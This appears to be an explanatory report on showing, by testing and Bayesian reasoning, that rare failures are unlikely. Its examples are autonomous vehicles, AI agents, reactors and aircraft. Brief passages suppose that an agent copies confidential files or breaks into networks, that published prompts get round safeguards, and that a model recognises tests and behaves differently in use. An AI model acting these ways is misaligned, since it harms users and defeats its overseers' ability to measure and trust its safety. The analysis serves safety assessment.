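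They leave three options for a system whose requirement is too strict to verify. Its owners can deploy it with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, not deploy it, or accept a weaker requirement at first. They consider this a political judgement about acceptable risk, and think technical evidence shouldn't be stretched to settle it. An AI developer taking the third option might at first claim only a 1 in a million chance of failure and give the agent few users and little access, then widen both as the record of failure-free operation grows.

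### Conservative Bayesian inference

If the prior matters so much, an assessor has to choose it carefully. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend all of those probabilities. Many analysts choose a mathematically convenient curve instead, but when there have been no failures, the answer may depend mostly on the curve's shape.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that she can defend. It then calculates the lowest confidence after the test across all priors that fit those beliefs.

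Zhao and colleagues apply it to RAND's question of how far automated vehicles must drive without a death before an assessor can be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Two beliefs go in:

- The assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, which means no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles.
- She is certain that its death rate is at least 1 in a quadrillion miles, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is.

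She doesn't specify how the remaining 10% is spread over the higher rates, so the method assumes the least favourable case. It places the whole 10% just above the human rate, where the claim is false but the vehicle could still drive a long way without killing anyone. It places the 90% at exactly one hundredth of the human rate, the highest rate that fits her belief.

She starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is safe enough. 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply her odds by 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a safer vehicle is more likely to complete it. Over n miles the odds rise by a factor of e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two death rates, 1.08 per 100 million miles. The factor reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

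| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the 50% figure comes from the same formula. An assessor who gives the strong belief a 50% chance of being true needs almost exactly as many miles as RAND calculated, while one who is already 95% confident needs none. Prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing required, but only if the assessor was already close to the required confidence before testing.

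These beliefs can't support a claim that the vehicle is more than 100 times safer than human drivers, however far it drives, because the assessor said nothing about rates below one-hundredth of the human rate. For claims close to 100 times safer, the method requires many more miles than RAND's does.

For the agent, the corresponding prior is 90% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion sessions, which would cut the 30 million sessions to about 7.5 million. With only 10% confidence in that rate, the developer would need about 52 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a vehicle developer could justify the stronger prior with a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, since engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. An agent with open-ended access to other programs has no equivalent safe stop for everything it might do. Conventional software that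 limits the agent's permissions would justify some confidence about the actions it blocks, but not about harm done through the actions it allows.

### When failure records lack detail

Conservative Bayesian inference is conservative only relative to the data the assessor supplies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) studies what happens when a failure record omits the type of failure.

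The paper's example is a monitor that decides whether an automated vehicle may carry out a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A detailed log shows which error occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor was wrong. The assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor errs in fewer than about 1 in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below a somewhat higher limit.

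Before any failure, the assessor needs the same number of decisions with either log. After one failure, the numbers differ greatly. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. An assessor with the detailed log then needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain her confidence, while an assessor with the coarse log needed only about a thousandth as many.

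Knowing which kind of error occurred can make the assessor less confident. Suppose she knows that the monitor missed a danger. A sceptic can argue that a monitor good enough to meet the target would rarely make errors, and that almost all of them would be false alarms. The miss is then strong evidence that this monitor doesn't meet the target. A sceptic who knows only that some error occurred can't make this argument, so the worst case that the method finds is milder than it should be. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, a single miss reduces her worst-case confidence to zero, and no further run of correct decisions restores it.

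Salako and Muhammad conclude that an assessor who uses coarse data as cautiously as she can may still reach a dangerously optimistic claim. They propose repeating the calculation for every way of dividing the failures into types and using the lowest confidence. Their figures come from an illustrative example with vehicle software and apply only between significant updates to that software, so the factor of a thousand would not carry over to an AI agent. The same mechanism could still affect an agent's records, because a log that records "unauthorised action" without separating a deleted file from a break-in would leave out the same kind of information.

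### Assumptions behind the calculation

The 3/n bound depends on four assumptions, and a frontier model strains all of them.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. A system may meet a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault, or its first failure may corrupt its internal state and cause more. Agent failures can cluster too. If someone publishes a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, thousands of people may use it on the same day. Suppose that sessions come in groups of 1,000 that all succeed or fail together. Then 30 million failure-free sessions provide only 30,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000.

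Salako and Zhao find that when failures can cluster, an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system will eventually become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate. This is because a very long clean run also fits a system that works well in calm conditions but fails repeatedly in rough ones it hasn't yet met.

**The system has to stay the same throughout.** A model could stay unchanged for the 11 days that 30 million sessions would take, though GPT-6 Sol had a successor after only seven days. A model like Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired after one year, could not reach the three years needed for a claim of 1 in a billion. Failures also shorten the record. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a developer that redesigns its vehicle after a death may make the earlier data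 obsolete. Unless the developer can justify carrying evidence over from the old version, it has to start again.

Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real inputs, and say that nobody can yet use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. Road testing comes fairly close to meeting this requirement, since a car can be tested on the streets where it will carry passengers. Tests of agents are less representative because users keep finding new tasks for agents and some users are attackers. Attackers look for inputs on which a model fails and use them repeatedly, so its failure rate can rise after millions of safe sessions even if the model hasn't changed. A model that recognises tests would also make them unrepresentative, because it could behave differently in use.

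The 3/n bound assumes that the developer notices every severe failure. A fatal car crash is hard to overlook, but an agent might copy confidential files without anyone finding out for months. If the developer notices only a fraction f of severe failures, the bound from a record with no known failures becomes 3/(fn). Noticing 1 failure in 10 would raise the number of sessions needed from 30 million to 300 million. The developer would also have to know f, which is difficult for a kind of failure that it has never seen.

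Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Software can run in thousands of copies at once, so an AI developer could probably afford 30 million simulated sessions. But Littlewood and Strigini warned that as testing increases, confidence becomes limited by doubts about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results catches every failure. Running more sessions would not resolve either doubt.

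### Engineers who reject failure probabilities for software

Some engineers think that nobody should attach failure probabilities to software. Unlike a pump, which wears out at a measurable rate, a program has its faults from the start and is either correct or incorrect. Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues they respect who consider it infeasible to estimate the probability of failure from design faults, and who think that demanding such numbers wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. These engineers want better methods of building and checking software, without a failure rate for the result.

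Butler and Finelli share much of this pessimism about measurement, but they explain why software failures still look random. A program with a fault fails only on certain inputs, and those inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world. The argument is stronger for frontier models, which usually generate their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time.

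The objection to false precision is stronger. A figure like 1 in a billion can easily look like a measurement when it is mostly someone's prior, as in the examples above. The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178B, avoids the problem by setting no error rates for software, on the grounds that no method of estimating them deserves enough confidence. It relies on good development practice and documentation instead. Some engineers defend the standard by citing the 1993 paper, which shows that testing can't verify a rate of 1 in a billion hours.

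Littlewood and Strigini reject that use of their argument. They argue that people who prefer one set of practices to another are already claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, and that they can't settle the disagreement without discussing how often accidents happen. They also think a calculation that shows little reason to believe a claim of 1 in a billion is useful, because the people deciding whether to deploy the system need to know that. Leaving out the number does not remove the doubt. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter practices for more critical software, yet in 2011 its users still did not agree on what failure rate they could claim for a system built with those practices.

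## Using an earlier version's record after a model changes

If a developer replaces its agent after 30 million failure-free sessions, the count for the new agent strictly speaking starts at zero, because the 3/n bound applies to one unchanged system. But the old record may still be relevant, since the two agents may have a great deal in common. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), assessors often either reuse all of such a record or discard it. Reusing all of it can make them overconfident, and discarding it requires a lot of new testing.

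### "No worse than the existing system"

Several industries approve a changed product by comparing it with the one it replaces. French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe overall as before. Ziosi and colleagues describe this kind of rule as allowing a developer to add one risk if it removes at least as much risk elsewhere. In the United States, a new medical device can go through a simplified approval process if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The safety standard IEC 61508 and its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, allow "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a component's past service.

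None of these rules determines how much of the old record still counts once the product has changed. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, 2020) were surprised to find that nobody had formally defined "no worse than the existing system", although practitioners in different industries rely on the idea.

In a safety case, this kind of comparison is a substitution. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for a British defence laboratory, define substitution as turning a claim about one object into a claim about an equivalent one, and they add a side claim to justify the step. So a developer who argues that its new agent is safe because the old one was safe needs separate evidence that the two are equivalent in the ways that affect safety.

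### The same car in a different season

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to find out how much an old record is worth. In their example, an automated vehicle drives in one city through autumn and winter and then through spring and summer, with the same software. They count its use in scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road. The vehicle has one failure probability per scenario in winter and another in summer, and the assessor knows neither. She starts with these beliefs:

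- She is 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios, and 80% confident of the same for summer.
- She is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones.

She wants to claim that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The table shows the least favourable prior, worked out from the paper's stated beliefs, for a vehicle that has completed 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure. The last column gives each prior weight multiplied by the chance of that record.

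| Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Prior weight | Weight after the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 62.1% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |
| Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 8.2% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 3.0% |

The claim is true in the top two rows, which hold 62.1 of the remaining 73.3 points, so the assessor's confidence is 84.7%. Winter driving greatly reduces the weight of the bottom row, because a vehicle that bad would probably have failed by now. It doesn't reduce the weight of the third row, where the vehicle is perfect in winter and worse in summer. The benefit of the winter record therefore levels off, because no amount of winter driving removes the assessor's doubt that the vehicle is "no worse" in summer.

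Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The prior in the table gives a similar figure, about 160. They also report that adding the winter record to 200 summer scenarios raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. These percentages appear too high, because the prior in the table fits every belief they list and yields 82.7% without the winter record and 84.7% with it. Their broader conclusion that old evidence can replace a much smaller amount of new evidence still holds.

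This example involves an unchanged system in a new setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but a new AI model is a changed system that people often use in new settings too.

### Replacing the system itself

Littlewood and colleagues study a new system that takes over an old one's job in the same environment, which is closer to a model update. Their typical example is a reactor's emergency shutdown software. Suppose an assessor knows that the old software fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and is 90% confident that the new software is no worse. In the worst case, she must allow for a 10% chance that the new software fails every time, which puts its overall probability of failure per demand at about 1 in 10. Even if she were certain that it was no worse, she could claim only the old software's 1 in 1,000.

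Tests of the new software quickly rule out the most extreme possibilities. The next table is for an assessor who is 99% confident that the old software fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new software is no worse.

| Tests the new software has passed | Worst-case average failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 195 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

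Further testing can't take the result below 1 in 1,000, because the old software might have only just met its limit and the new software might be exactly as good. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to give some weight to the possibility that the old software was much better than its limit. If she is also 50% confident that the old software had no faults, 10,000 successful tests bring the worst case down to about 1 in 27,000.

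Littlewood and colleagues show that using an assessor's beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if she is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the new system passes 100,000 tests, after which the worst-case average failure probability is 1 in 38,000. Using the old system's prior gives about 1 in 112,000. The worst-case figure is higher because a sceptic can suppose that, if the old system was bad, the new one is just good enough to pass the tests and still fails fairly often.

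Using the old version's record can require more testing than ignoring it. In one example, with 90% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, it takes 100,000 tests to support a failure probability of about 1 in 9,000. A standard calculation without the old record requires about 40,000. With complete confidence that the new version is no worse, and a stricter target, using the old record cuts the number of tests by almost half.

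Littlewood and colleagues also give reasons why the belief that a changed system is no worse than the old one can be wrong. A programmer who fixes one bug may introduce another. A new component may meet its specification more reliably than the old one and still make the system less safe, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform on Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has quantified the belief that a system is no worse, though they think it may sometimes be feasible.

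Salako and Muhammad summarise later work that extends these methods to automated vehicles that keep changing. That work shows that operating data from before a change can strengthen a safety claim when there is little data from after it.

### Comparisons with other models in AI policy

The EU has adopted a version of "no worse" for AI. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks signatories to publish summaries of their risk assessments, except for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that companies also need no outside evaluators for a model already shown to be comparably safe. Under the code, two models are "similar" if the company assumes, from the information available to it, that they are materially alike in their capabilities, their tendencies and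 what their tools and access allow. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, this judgement depends partly on benchmark scores. Benchmarks are a reasonable test of similar ability, but they are little help in judging whether two models have similar rates of a failure too rare to appear in them.

Developers' policies more often refer to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible baselines as human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. The previous-model baseline is closest to the engineers' "no worse" standard. The British government's AI safety institute used it in 2024 to assess an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

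Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. The table describes the framework versions in force in October 2025.

| Developer | Baseline | Effect of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival model that has passed, or will soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards |
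| OpenAI | A rival model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if overall risk does not meaningfully increase |
| Google DeepMind | Public models of similar ability with weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its security level |
| Meta | The world without "this particular model" | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the harm would not occur without it |
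| Microsoft | Other available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download | Microsoft considers the capability that its model adds |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Amazon considers any material help beyond these |

Comparing a model with those already available is useful because strict safeguards may prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from a free model. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, for which frontier developers have no failure data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight models that only reproduce cheap, widely available capabilities, but adds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with these baselines.

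A developer using a rival's model as its baseline would have to establish what that model can do and how well its safeguards work, and rivals keep some of that information secret. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. The argument that weaker safeguards add no risk also assumes that harm doesn't grow with the number of users, which seems wrong for harms such as bad advice to people in a mental health crisis.

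Marginal risk can look small even when every developer is reckless. In an example adapted from the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 96% with any two of them and 99.2% with all three, so each developer can truthfully say that its own work adds only about 3 percentage points.

### A baseline that rises with each release

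Comparing each model with the previous one allows risk to build up. Suppose a developer releases any model that is at most 10% riskier than the one before it. The risk could more than double after eight releases and grow nearly tenfold after 24, although every release followed the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If developers use the second baseline, each model can look only slightly riskier than what already exists, even as the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they specify it.

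Comparing every new model with the same old one reveals gradual increases in risk, but the comparison gets harder as the old model ages. Its record reflects the tools, users and attackers of its time, and few people still have reason to test it. A developer could compare each model with the previous one, which it can test in the same conditions, and also with a fixed limit on total risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths from a common cause like heart attacks than from a rare one like shark attacks. It also discusses whether a company's baseline should include its own existing models. If it does, having already released a dangerous model can make the company's next one appear to add less risk.

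The rules can also change between versions. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in developers' safety frameworks, describes a framework that at first barred the release of a model with a "high" risk result and later allowed it with safeguards that reduce the risk. The developer disclosed this change in its change log. But a model that passes under the later framework has met a different standard from one that passed under the earlier framework, so passing both times does not show that the two models are equally safe.

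### New capabilities and the belief in "no worse"

The calculation by Littlewood and colleagues shows how valuable an earlier model's record could be to an AI developer. Suppose the developer knows that its old agent took a severe unauthorised action in 1 in 10 million sessions, and its new agent has completed 100,000 representative sessions without one. The table applies the formula to this example at different levels of confidence that the new agent is no worse than the old one.

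| Confidence in "no worse" | Worst-case average rate before testing | Worst-case average rate after 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1.4 per 10 million |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 4.9 per 10 million |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 29 per 10 million |

With the new sessions alone, the 3/n bound would be 300 per 10 million. This is an upper limit and the other figure is an average, so they measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide. Even an assessor who is only 50% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one gains a lot from the old record.

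A frontier developer, however, has neither input. It doesn't know its old agent's rate of severe failure, for the reasons given in earlier sections, and it has little basis for choosing between 50% and 99%. It could estimate both numbers for mild, common failures, but it hardly needs the old record for those, since it can measure the new agent directly within days.

New capabilities make it hardest to rely on an earlier version's record for the worst harms. An old agent may have a clean record because it lacked the skill to break into a well-defended network. In that case, none of its 30 million sessions shows an agent that could have broken in but refrained. If the new agent has the skill, the old record is no evidence about how it will use that skill, although the record may still be informative about simpler harms, such as deleting a user's files.

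Published comparisons between versions can provide some support. For example, the OpenAI test described earlier is a good reason to believe that GPT-6 Astra is no worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its permitted targets under pressure. But risk also depends on how often attempts succeed. If a new agent tries a harmful action half as often but each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed, it causes five times as much harm on average.

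The same thing can happen with misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model built for step-by-step reasoning, as an example. If users can still get round a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical. A developer that measured only how often the safeguards failed might find no change between versions and conclude that the new model was no worse.

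A developer could instead divide its safety claim by capability. For actions that both agents can carry out, it could give the old record reduced weight and test the new agent in the same conditions. For actions that only the new agent can carry out, it would treat the agent as having no record. This would require capability tests thorough enough to find the new skills before users do.

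## How new reactors, aircraft and spacecraft are approved without an operating history

An AI developer that treats a new agent as having no record is in the same position as the builder of a first-of-a-kind reactor, aircraft or spacecraft. Regulators have approved such systems for decades, relying on tests of parts and smaller versions and on calculations that predict how the full system will behave.

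### Testing a reactor that nobody has built

US law gives a company two ways to win approval for a reactor that differs significantly from designs licensed before 1997 or uses innovative safety features. Both are set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. The first is to show through analysis, tests, experience or a combination that each safety feature works and that the features don't interfere with one another, and to have enough data to check the company's computer models across normal operation and accidents. The second is to build and test a prototype plant, in which case the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may require a particular site or extra safety equipment to protect the public during the tests.

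Westinghouse used analysis and tests, without a prototype, for its AP1000 reactor. Most reactors need electric pumps to cool the fuel after an accident, but the AP1000's emergency cooling uses gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2004) describes how it works. If a cooling pipe breaks:

1. Two tanks of cold water, held at the reactor's own pressure, begin to drain into it.
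2. When either tank falls to 67.5% full, valves start to open in stages and release steam, which lowers the pressure. The last stage opens at 20%.
3. Once the pressure drops below about 48 atmospheres, compressed nitrogen pushes in more water from two other tanks.
4. When the pressure is within about one atmosphere of that in the surrounding building, a much larger tank drains into the reactor by gravity.

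If the valves don't open, the pressure stays too high for the large tank to drain. Gravity also provides much less force than a pump, so a small imbalance elsewhere in the system can disrupt the flow. The nuclear industry had very little experience with any of this equipment except the nitrogen tanks.

Westinghouse had first developed these safety systems for a smaller reactor, the AP600, and tested both individual components and scale models of the whole cooling system that used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. A model in Italy had the AP600's full height and pressure but 1/395 of its power and volume, and Hochreiter and Ogrins (1998) report that it simulated thirteen accidents. Another, the APEX facility at Oregon State University, had a quarter of the height and ran at reduced pressure. NRC staff wanted both models because the safety systems must start while the pressure is still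 high and keep working after it has fallen. Nobody had sufficiently checked the existing computer models at low pressure and with such weak driving forces.

APEX, a quarter-height model of the reactor, is useful because engineers know how to convert its results to full scale. The time water takes to drain under gravity is proportional to the square root of the height, so events in APEX happen in about half the time they would take in the reactor.

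The AP1000 produces about 1,117 megawatts of electricity and the AP600 about 600. Westinghouse argued that the larger reactor was only an incremental change and that the AP600 tests covered it. This is the kind of substitution described in the previous section, and the NRC checked it one physical process at a time. Most of the tests carried over. But steam rushing out through the last valves carries water with it, and the core needs that water. The AP600 tests did not cover this process well enough for the more powerful reactor, so the NRC asked for new data. Those data exposed weaknesses in the computer models, which led to additional calculations.

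The NRC also sponsored eight APEX tests of accidents worse than the design had to withstand, in which two or more safety systems failed together. The NRC's *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* reports that the core stayed cool in most of them. But when two of the four last-stage valves failed on one side of the reactor, the water fell low enough to uncover the core during some pipe breaks. The tests therefore showed roughly how many failures the design could tolerate. The first full-size AP1000 started up in China in 2018, fourteen years after the NRC's safety report.

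### Safety margins and component records

Engineers don't need an exact prediction if they leave enough room for error. Under US rules, a reactor's metal fuel cladding must stay below 1,204 °C in accident calculations, though it melts at about 1,850 °C. Westinghouse gave its model of the AP1000's containment building unfavourable starting conditions, so that errors would be more likely to overstate the danger. Aircraft designers must build a wing to carry one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. A margin protects people only if it is larger than the error in the calculations, so engineers have to know roughly how large that error can be.

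New reactors also contain many familiar parts. The AP600's designers chose components with a history of use partly so that they wouldn't need a prototype. If a thousand similar valves at other plants have failed to open on 1 attempt in 100, an analyst can use that rate, which engineers call generic component data, as a first estimate for a valve in a plant that has never run.

### Fault trees and event trees

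Component records give the probability of a meltdown only if someone works out which combinations of failures would cause one. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, tried to estimate that probability. One estimate implied two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, and another implied that a single reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one such accident. The staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

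In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes Rasmussen's plan to combine fault trees, more powerful computers and the growing stock of operating data. The study took three years and cost $3 million, and the NRC published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

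An event tree starts with a mishap and follows it forward, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

The following example uses a simplified version of the AP1000's cooling system and invented numbers. Suppose that a small leak occurs once in 500 reactor-years, and that:

- the high-pressure tanks fail to drain 1 time in 1,000;
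- the valves fail to open automatically 1 time in 5,000;
- operators who have to open the valves by hand fail 1 time in 20;
- the large tank fails to drain 1 time in 10,000.

A falling water level in the high-pressure tanks triggers the automatic signal to open the valves. If these tanks don't drain, there is no signal, and the operators have to open the valves. In 100 million reactor-years there would be 200,000 leaks, which the event tree divides as follows.

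| High-pressure tanks drain? | Valves open? | Large tank drains? | Leaks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 199,740 | Core safe |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 | Core damage |
| Yes | No | Cannot | 40 | Core damage |
| No | Yes, by hand | Yes | 190 | Core safe |
| No | Yes, by hand | No | 0.02 | Core damage |
| No | No | Cannot | 10 | Core damage |

About 70 of the leaks damage the core, or one per 1.4 million reactor-years. An analyst who forgot where the signal comes from, and used 1 in 5,000 for the valves on every path, would put 0.04 in the last row instead of 10 and get a total of 60 instead of 70. Analysts therefore have to work out at each branch how the earlier failures change the probability.

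The figure of 1 in 5,000 comes from a fault tree. Suppose the valves are in two separate lines, either of which is enough, and each line sticks 1 time in 100. If the lines stick independently, both stick 1 time in 10,000. The valves also stay shut if the control computer fails to send its signal, which the analyst puts at 1 time in 10,000. Either failure alone keeps the valves shut, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets 2 in 10,000, or 1 in 5,000.

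A full study repeats this for every kind of mishap and adds up the frequencies of the paths that damage the core. EDF Energy did so for the proposed British version of the EPR, a European reactor design. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives an example total of 3.8 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, or about one every 26,000 reactor-years.

Limited data made the Reactor Safety Study's results uncertain. An NRC history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), finds that the study's executive summary nevertheless presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the calculations justified. Critics attacked the calculations, which the next section compares with later experience.

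### Software that shuts down a reactor

In the example, an analyst can take the valve's failure rate from records at other plants, but the control computer's program may be new and so have no such records. The same problem arises with a reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

Littlewood and Strigini cite limits of 1 failure in 10 million demands for Sizewell B and 1 in a billion for the proposed British EPR. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating these limits would take 30 million failure-free demands for Sizewell B and 3 billion for the EPR. If a simulated demand takes a minute, one computer would need 57 years for Sizewell B and 5,700 years for the EPR. A thousand computers would need three weeks for Sizewell B and almost six years for the EPR, provided that the simulations were realistic and caught every failure.

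Engineers can reduce the testing they need by using two different systems. Sizewell B, for example, has a second protection system that doesn't run on software. If one system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, another fails on 1 in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10 million. Testing the two systems separately would take 30,000 and 3,000 failure-free demands instead of 30 million. The combined claim depends heavily on independence, which is more plausible between a computer and simple hardware than between two computers. Both could still fail together if the engineers gave them the same mistaken specification.

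### US reactor rules in 2026

On 25 March 2026, the NRC announced Part 53, which it described as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades (NRC, 2026). It took effect on 29 April, but companies can still use the two older licensing routes (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). According to the law firm K&L Gates in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), probabilistic risk assessment is central to the new route and largely complementary in the older ones.

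Part 53 changes little about what counts as evidence. Its *Design requirements* section still calls for analysis, tests, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination of these, and the evidence must cover the conditions each safety feature will meet over the plant's lifetime.

In July the NRC proposed rewriting much of the older rules. Its chairman told POWER, for *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, that he hoped to have a final version ready for the commission's review around the end of the year. In the autumn the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use data from demonstration reactors sponsored by the Departments of Energy and War to support a commercial licence. Companies must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The Vanguard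 USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) dates the accompanying guidance to 23 November.

Opponents of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, were concerned that it could bypass independent civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replied that it will still review every application independently. This requires capable reviewers, and a commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had lost some of its most experienced people. The AP1000 case shows why such reviewers matter, because NRC staff found the gap in the AP600 tests.

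### The one-in-a-billion target for aircraft

Airliner designers must show that each catastrophic failure condition, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. US regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. Because the 100 was a rough guess, the target is also rough.

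Designers can often meet the target for hardware by adding spare equipment. If each of three flight-control computers breaks down once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, all three break down in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But if they run the same program, a fault in it could stop all three at once.

The aviation industry therefore treats software separately. Its standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. Developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, and 26 for Level D. The objectives cover work such as tracing each requirement to the code. Neither DO-178C nor its predecessor, DO-178B, gives a failure rate for any level.

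Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) defends this position with the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If the program started running on 1 March 2016, it would complete 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then fail the next day. Running 35,040 copies for an hour each on an ordinary day wouldn't reveal the fault either.

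It is still not obvious how meeting 71 objectives about documents and code could justify a one-in-a-billion target. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that good development practice gives reviewers confidence that the software has no catastrophic faults at all. Let c be the probability that it has none, and f the chance per flight that it fails if it does have one. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

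c + (1 − c)(1 − f)^n.

The second term shrinks with each flight, but c stays the same. If c is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing catastrophically, even over the 100 million to a billion flights that a successful aircraft type might make.

Flight tests add some protection in case the software does have a fault. Rushby and colleagues estimate that an aircraft makes about 1,000 test flights before approval, which alone would show only that the software fails on fewer than 1 flight in 300. They note that regulators don't need confidence in the aircraft's whole lifetime at approval, because only a few aircraft will fly in the first six months. If ten aircraft each make four flights a day for 180 days, they will make 7,200 flights. With c at 99% and the least favourable value of f, the chance of a catastrophic software failure during those flights is about 0.7%. An assessor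 who relied on the test flights alone, and used the formula from Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper, would find only a 12% chance (1,000/8,200) of completing them safely. If those flights are safe, the record will be about eight times as long after six months and can support a larger fleet for the next six.

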